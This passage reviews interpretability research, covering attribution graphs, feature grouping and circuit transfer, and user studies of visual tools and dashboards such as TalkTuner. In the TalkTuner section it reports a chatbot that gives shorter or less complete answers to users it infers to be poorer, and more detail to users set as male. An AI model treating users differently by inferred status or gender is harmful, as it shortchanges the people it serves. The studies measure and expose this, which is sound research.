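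Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear evidence for the plausible guess that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the question.

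These additions make the rest of the graph less exact. To assign each arrow to particular heads, the researchers used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer simple sums. The tool also doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to the other tokens. Error nodes prevented the researchers from finding out how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

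Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace attention without a replacement model. The nodes in their graphs are whole attention heads and MLP layers, and each arrow is a signal that helps make a head attend to a particular token. On sentences where the model has to identify who received something, the graphs for Gemma 2 2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 arrows. A language model found usable descriptions for 63% of the signals in the smallest GPT-2 model but only 31% in Gemma, under a lenient standard that only required a description to distinguish typical examples from random ones better than chance. HeadVis, a viewer described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, lets users study one head across many texts.

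The graph also omits inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are suppressed by features for well-known people. This suppression is an important part of the explanation when the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features have no nodes in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", which a user who looks only at the Jordan graph has no reason to do.

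### Who decides which features belong together

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Their own groups involved judgement. For example, the box for Michael Jordan in one graph includes features for other celebrities and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They grouped these features together because all of them contributed to the answer "basketball". Another analyst might draw the boundary elsewhere, which would change the arrows between the boxes.

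Grouping features also makes them look more general than they are. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would therefore contain different features from one prompt to the next, although the diagrams would look the same.

Grouping and labelling the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gave the task to a language model, which sorted the features using short descriptions of them. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. The test prompts required an unstated intermediate step, such as Texas in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In 97 of 100 cases, the language model created a group for that step. Strengthening these groups made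 the right answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show how the calculation worked. The language model had no access to the arrows or the features' positions in the graph, so it could not distinguish features with similar descriptions but different functions. Automatic annotation may be more useful for choosing which graphs a person should examine. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another model pick out ten, two of which they found interesting. In one, the model predicts "Fork" after text in which a highway "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to output a river's name.

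*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups individual MLP units by what they do. For each unit, the program calculates which words in the prompt activate it and which possible answers it makes more or less likely. Two units that both respond to "Dallas" go in different groups if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. On the questions about capitals, a language model's descriptions predicted the effects on the answers better (average correlation 0.81) than people's descriptions (0.65). For the words that activate the units, both kinds of description had an average correlation of about 0.78. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups, so the result depends partly on that choice.

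However features are grouped, a group should pass a test that a random selection of important features would fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) includes such a test. The experimenter suppresses the features labelled with one place and strengthens those labelled with another, then repeats the intervention with equally influential features chosen without regard to their labels. If both versions had the same effect on the model's answer, the labels would have added no information about what the features do.

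### From one prompt to a general account

Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to the record of a single run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up patterns that span many inputs. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. The attribution graphs for addition instead contain features for particular combinations of digits, and a user would not guess from them that the helix exists.

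A diagram of fixed connection weights, like those for image networks, would apply to every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculated such weights between transcoder features, but many of the largest weights linked features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect in practice. Restricting the diagram to features active on two-digit additions made most of the connections understandable. For broader topics, researchers still have to compare many graphs for individual prompts.

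Even similar prompts may require different explanations. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. They created variants of four tasks, extracted a circuit for each variant, and checked whether it also explained the model's behaviour on a related variant. Both circuits did so in 43 of the 136 pairs, one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

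In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. Graphs of features might transfer to other prompts better or worse than this circuit did, but someone who explains the output for one prompt should test a few variants before concluding that the model solves the task that way.

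A high score on a whole dataset doesn't solve this problem. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, and the standard method returned a single circuit that scored well on both. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) add in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that such scores depend on how the experimenter switches off the rest of the network. A different choice can reverse the ranking of two methods, so their software reports several checks side by side.

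### Graphs for models that handle images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapts attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model turns each picture into 256 image tokens and processes them together with the text. Users can interpret a feature that is active on words by reading examples, but image tokens have no readable content, so the researchers add heatmaps of the areas that the image-processing part of the model attended to. Their case studies include an error about a hand with six fingers and the association between Mars and a space shuttle.

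They left the grouping to human experts, whom they consider more accurate than the automatic methods. They also ran their interventions on the version of the model that contains the transcoders, so the results can confirm that the graph describes this version but are weaker evidence about the original Gemma.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the graphs to models that generate images. In one such model, researchers tried to correct the colour it usually gave to an object. Choosing features from the graph worked more often than choosing features that tended to be active together, and it damaged the object less often, though it still ruined about a third of the objects.

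### Taking the weights apart instead

In any graph built from transcoders, the replacement model may reach the right answer by a different route than the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making the same small change in the original 18-layer model and in its corrected replacement. One layer later, the directions of the two effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences then grew from layer to layer. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but longer paths need more testing.

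The replacement sometimes captures very little of the original model's computation. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so a user could not trace the refusal back to the request. Unusual inputs like this one matter to auditors, but they are the inputs a transcoder has been trained on least.

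Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid imitating the model. They split its weights into small pieces that add up to the original weights, each of which looks for one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. The first layer of the two-unit network at the beginning needs only one such piece:

- it calculates *a* − *b*
- it adds 0.5 times the result to unit 1 and −0.25 times the result to unit 2

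For *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, this gives 2 and −1, the same sums as before. Both units depend on the difference between the inputs. This is explicit in the piece but hard to see from the list of six weights.

The method is trained to find pieces of a language model, only a few of which are necessary for any given input. Removing the unnecessary pieces in any combination should leave the output the same, even when a computer picks the combination to change the output as much as possible. This test is stricter than checking that the pieces together reproduce the right output, because it eventually exposes any piece that was wrongly counted as unnecessary. The method works on attention as well as MLP layers. Many of the pieces it finds in attention are spread over several heads, so a diagram with one node per head would miss them.

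Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces as nodes in attribution graphs, for instance to study how a model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They also edited some weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the expected effect. Their model has four layers and 67 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of the Llama model in the study of verb agreement. Nobody can yet use such a graph to examine a chatbot, and users would have many more pieces to label and group in a larger model.

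## What users learn from these tools

A display can match a network's computation and still teach its users little. To find out what people gain from a tool, researchers have to test it on them. Their studies measure four different outcomes:

| Outcome | Usual measure | Why a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the tool | usability questionnaires and rankings | a pleasant tool may explain very little |
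| Feeling that one understands | self-rated understanding, confidence or trust | people can feel sure of a wrong explanation |
| Predicting the network correctly | guesses compared with the network's behaviour, or a quiz | the questions may be too easy or too general |
| Finding a real fault | the number of planted faults that people find, or new faults that others can confirm | planted faults may differ from those that occur in practice |

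A user might enjoy a display of the two-unit network and feel certain that it adds its inputs. They would then predict an output of 10 for the inputs 7 and 3, but the correct output is 4. A user who predicts ordinary outputs correctly could still miss a fault that occurs only with rare inputs.

### A high usability score without a test of learning

The tool in the *NeuroViz* study animates the training of a small network. Green pulses carry activations forward, red pulses carry the error back, and each weight changes when the red pulse arrives. The study compared the tool with six others, including TensorFlow Playground. Thirty-one graduate students in computer science and data science spent five to seven minutes on each tool, in random order, and then filled in questionnaires.

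The main measure was the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Scores above 68 are above average, and those above 80.3 count as excellent. NeuroViz scored 80.97 and TensorFlow Playground 77.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other five tools scored between 59.76 and 67.18. The researchers report that NeuroViz scored significantly higher than four of them, but they corrected twice for making six comparisons. With the usual single correction, NeuroViz also scored significantly higher than the fifth, CNN Explainer.

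Judging by these scores, the students liked NeuroViz, but the study didn't measure whether they learned from it, because they had no set tasks and took no test. All of them had already studied neural networks. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the other tools served different purposes. Netron, which came last, displays only the structure of a network and was never meant to show training.

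The study also reports that over 70% of participants came to see neural network training as more transparent. That is 19 of the 26 people who gave a clear answer. The question covered all the tools together, so the answers can't show how much NeuroViz contributed. Asked for the most effective tool, 12 students chose TensorFlow Playground and 10 chose NeuroViz.

### Teaching tools and a quiz

In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) present a teaching tool that they later tested with a quiz. It runs the language model GPT-2 in the user's browser and draws the text's path through the model. Users can type their own text, open any step to see the mathematics, and adjust settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses the next token.

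The researchers recruited 90 people who knew little about generative AI and randomly assigned each to the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video series. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions from memory. Those who had used the tool got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group.

People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did but scored no better than the blog's readers. Self-ratings alone would have made the video look as effective as the tool. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding.

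The tool's advantage was clearest over the blog on the question about temperature and similar settings, which its users could try out, and over the video on the overall structure of a transformer. Its lead over both on attention, which many learners find hardest, was not quite statistically significant.

The quiz covered general facts about transformers, so it didn't test whether users could predict what GPT-2 would do with a new sentence. Participants took it straight after the lesson, and the researchers excluded 38 of the 128, mostly because they showed signs of not engaging with the material. The result therefore applies to motivated learners over a short period.

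Transformer Explainer was also one of the competing tools in the NeuroViz study, where it received a usability score of 66.85, slightly below average. The two studies had different participants and allowed different amounts of time, but their contrasting results are a reason not to treat a usability score as a measure of how well a tool teaches.

### AI-written explanations and how ELIA checks them

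Another way to help newcomers is to have an AI system explain the display. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a tool that shows a 7-billion-parameter language model in three ways:

- a heatmap of how much each input token contributed to each output token
- a map that compares the user's prompt with typical prompts for tasks such as translation, using the averages of their hidden representations, which the researchers call function vectors
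- a circuit graph of the model's features

A second model, which can read images, receives each display with a summary of the data and writes an explanation in plain language.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions about each page of ELIA. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and score, and concluded that the system reduced barriers to comprehension. But scores were high in every group, so the questions may have been easy, and a study of 18 people could miss a real link. No group used ELIA without the written explanations, so their effect is unknown. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context.

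In their comments, users praised the map as very clear, found the heatmaps confusing, and were often overwhelmed by the main circuit graph.

#### What "verified" means

ELIA also checks its explanations and shows users the result. The model that writes the explanations splits them into separate claims. A program compares claims about numbers with the data, and the same model checks the more abstract claims under rules meant to stop it from automatically approving its own claims. Across the published results, a total of 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed.

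The examples in the paper's appendix show that a claim can pass without being fully supported. For the prompt "The capital of France is", one claim was that the token "The" played a significant part because it set a formal tone. It passed because the token's average attribution was above a threshold, which supports the claim that the token mattered but not the explanation about tone. Another claim was that high activations in the last layers suggested strong confidence in the output. The verifying model approved it on the general principle that late layers combine information, without checking how confident the language model was.

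Claims about features have a similar problem. The model that wrote the explanations had also labelled the features, based on the tokens that activate them most. When an explanation mentioned a feature for "country-related terms", the check confirmed that the feature had this label, but not that the label was right.

Eidt and Feldhus provide better evidence for the circuits themselves. Switching off the features and paths that ELIA selected changed the output much more than switching off random ones. This supports ELIA's choice of features but doesn't show that the sentences describing them are accurate. A user who sees "verified" next to a sentence is unlikely to distinguish evidence for the features from evidence for the sentence.

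### Experts who trusted the display too much

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether experts can use a visual tool to find faults. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used one of two tools that show how much a column, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction. The models were based on decision trees rather than neural networks, but people who use neural network displays also need to question the charts they see.

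The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions had an odd spike at that age.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| The same employer listed under several names | 1 of 11 |
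| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants found an average of 2.5 problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. One participant noticed the effect at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

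Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the column names rearranged, so that the least important columns appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion and rated the model about as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants considered it more ready than not.

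Neither study included people who worked without a tool, so the results can't show whether the charts helped or harmed. But experts in the studies could feel confident while failing to recognise a fault shown on the screen. Kaur et al. (2024) report that several later studies found similar misuse and over-trust among practitioners and lay people. Displays of hidden representations may be more prone to these problems, since users know what age and income are but have no independent idea of what a unit should do.

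### A tool for radiologists

Domain experts can judge whether a network uses the right features, even if they know little about networks. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) describes an interface that draws on this expertise, for a network that classifies square patches of a mammogram and marks suspicious ones. To check whether the network picked up a particular detail, a radiologist draws around it. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, the tool measures how much the outline overlaps with the area where the unit was highly active, as a share of the total area the two cover. If the outline covers 100 pixels, a unit's active area covers 60, and they share 40, the overlap is 40/120, or 0.33. The tool highlights units with an overlap above 0.2. The radiologist can then view the patches that activate such a unit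 most and, if they have something in common, label the unit. Radiologists add labels during normal work, so nobody has to go through hundreds of units first. For each new patch, a bar chart shows how strongly the units with each label respond.

Overlap on one patch doesn't establish what a unit detects. The radiologist's check of other patches can miss a second feature the unit detects, as can any list of top examples. A wrong label would then affect every later report.

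Lu and Perer report no user study and acknowledge that the system lacks extensive evaluation. They want to find out whether radiologists feel that the network's decisions are more transparent. For patients, it matters more whether radiologists who use the interface overrule the network when it is wrong and accept its advice when it is right. A study could test this with mammograms for which the diagnosis is known.

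### TalkTuner and the chatbot's picture of its user

TalkTuner shows people what a chatbot has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It is for users who are not debugging a network or taking a course. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it for a Llama 2 chat model and describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024).

To read an attribute, the program adds an unfinished message from the chatbot, such as "I think the age of this user is", and takes the residual stream at its last token. A linear probe turns this vector into a probability:

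probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), with *z* = *θ* · *x*

Here *x* is the vector and *θ* holds the probe's learned weights. If *x* is (2, 1) and *θ* is (1, −0.5), then *z* is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Few real conversations come with reliable information about the user, so the researchers trained the probes on thousands of conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on simulated conversations that the researchers had not used for training.

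To change an attribute, the program adds a fixed direction to the hidden representation in ten of the model's layers. Directions from a second set of probes, which the researchers trained at the end of the user's message, worked better than those from the first set. For each attribute, the researchers asked the model 30 questions and generated two answers to each, with the attribute set to opposite values. GPT-4 matched the answers to their settings correctly in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the model's answer listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the answer was that there were no direct flights.

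#### What 19 people did with it

The 19 participants, most of them students or researchers, asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, a version with the dashboard, and a version that also let them change the attributes. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard showed their age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time. Across all turns, it was correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

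Readings that were wrong about the user were sometimes still useful. The dashboard showed one man as a woman, which explained why the chatbot recommended dresses to him. Such a dashboard is meant to show how the chatbot is treating the user. Comparing its readings with users' real attributes therefore doesn't separate the chatbot's errors about the user from the probe's errors in reading the chatbot.

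In one study, nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the plan shrank to eight days when he set his status to low, which the researchers had not expected. Three noticed that answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male.

A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because a chatbot may word its answer differently each time and the added direction may have side effects. The researchers' 120 test questions make a real influence plausible, but a user would need to repeat the comparison several times. The study also doesn't show how many biases the same people would have found by writing "I am a woman" or "I have little money" in the chat.

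Trust rose among some participants and fell among others. Ten linked their trust to how accurately the dashboard described them, while some who discovered stereotyped answers trusted the chatbot less. Their loss of trust was reasonable given what they had found, so designers shouldn't treat higher trust as the goal.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences, and seven worried about privacy. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) examines these concerns by asking 18 regular ChatGPT users how they feel about what a model can infer from their past conversations and who should have access to those inferences. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) studies controls by comparing ordinary prompting with interfaces that change the model's activations to suit a user's preferences, for example about cost. In one interface the user sets the preference with a slider, and in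 another the system infers it.

### Dashboards of the chatbot's own character

Other dashboards show the chatbot's traits instead of the user's. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half saw a circular chart of how strongly their instructions activated traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

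Users who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But compared with users who didn't see it, they didn't revise their instructions more often, create chatbots with measurably different traits, or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. They trusted the chatbot more at the end (5.60 against 5.13), but the change in trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the chart may not have caused the difference.

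Before anyone saw a chart, all participants predicted their chatbot's traits. Their predictions were significantly off for 11 of 15 traits, and they expected more empathy and honesty and less sycophancy than the model's activations indicated. Participants made no new predictions afterwards, so the study can't show whether the chart corrected these errors.

#### A larger trial

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested this with 246 people. They calculated the direction *v* of a trait by subtracting the average activations for answers with the opposite trait from those for answers with the trait. While the user chats, the score is

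score = *a* · *v* / |*v*|²

where *a* is the hidden representation at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers. If *v* is (3, 4) and *a* is (2, 1), the score is 10/25, or 0.4. The tool then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without a chart. In a second session, a random third again had no chart, another third saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and the rest saw a live version. The live version updated after every message, plotted each trait's history and pointed out the largest change. Participants then rated the chatbot on six traits, and the researchers calculated how far the ratings were from the average scores:

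error = square root of the average squared gap over the six traits

Ratings and scores range from −1 to 1. If they differ by 0.2 on five traits and by 1 on the sixth, the error is 0.45, so one large mistake counts heavily.

In the first session, errors were around 0.6 to 0.7, and ratings were less accurate after the chat than before it. In the second session, people with either chart did 0.36 standard deviations better than people without one, so a typical participant with a chart was closer to the scores than about 64% of those without. People with the live chart did 0.32 standard deviations better than people with the fixed one. The benefit came mostly in conversations with a role-playing chatbot, whose scores changed more. People without a chart became more confident during the study that they could predict the chatbot, while the others did not.

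This randomised study tests something close to prediction, but it scores participants against the same numbers that the chart displays. A participant could do well by copying the chart, without understanding the chatbot. Karny and colleagues reply that users had to judge the whole conversation, which takes more than reading off one value. But the live version showed the history of each trait, so users could estimate the average by eye.

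Whether a user's judgement counts as an error depends on how researchers measure the chatbot's behaviour. One participant asked for advice on making friends and on starting a career in audiobook narration, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The chatbot's average empathy score was −0.38, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. In another conversation, the score fell sharply when the topic changed to retirement savings. The score might partly reflect how emotional the topic is. If so, the first participant, who relied on the text, may have judged the chatbot's behaviour correctly.

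The researchers checked that the scores follow the trait level set in a chatbot's instructions and shift when a message is designed to bring out a trait. In an independent test, users would predict the chatbot's next answers, and other people would rate those answers without seeing the scores.

### Design choices

These studies bear on three design choices, the first of which is how much to show at the start. TalkTuner displays only the most likely value for each attribute and keeps the others in a menu. Transformer Explainer opens with the overall path of the text, and its designers added a step-by-step guide after some of the 145 people in an earlier usability test wanted a gentler introduction. These examples and the reactions to ELIA's circuit graph favour a simple first screen with details on request. Kaur and colleagues also cite an experiment in which too much information about a model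 made people more likely to follow its mistakes.

But a simple screen can leave out what users need. In the 2026 trial, people rated the fixed chart as clearer than the live one, but the live chart brought their ratings closer to the scores. None of these studies compared a short and a long first screen for the same tool, so how much to show at first remains a matter of judgement.

The second choice is whether to display uncertainty. TalkTuner shows a percentage next to each attribute, but this is the probe's confidence, which could be high even when the probe is wrong. Because the probes were trained on invented conversations, their percentages may also be less reliable with real people.

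The circular chart in the 2025 study drew all its scores in the same style, although some were less reliable than others. In the researchers' own check, the intended level of a trait explained up to 90% of the variation in its score, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Fading the less reliable wedges would have warned users without requiring new measurements. No study here compared a display with and without such warnings, so it is unclear whether users would take notice of them.

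The third choice is whether to let users intervene. TalkTuner's users found biases by changing an attribute and comparing the answers, something the display alone would not have allowed. But they filled in questionnaires only after using the plain chat window and the version with controls, not after using the display alone, so the study can't separate the effect of the controls from that of the display. Transformer Explainer combines its controls with diagrams and a written guide, and its quiz results don't isolate the effect of the controls either.

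Users also don't always use the controls they are given. In the 2025 study, they could rewrite their chatbot's instructions as often as they liked and see the chart change, but they wrote fewer than two versions on average. TalkTuner's users had a more obvious reason to experiment, because the dashboard described them personally and they could see the effect of that description with one click. Other tools could give users a similar reason by having them predict the effect of a change before they see the result.
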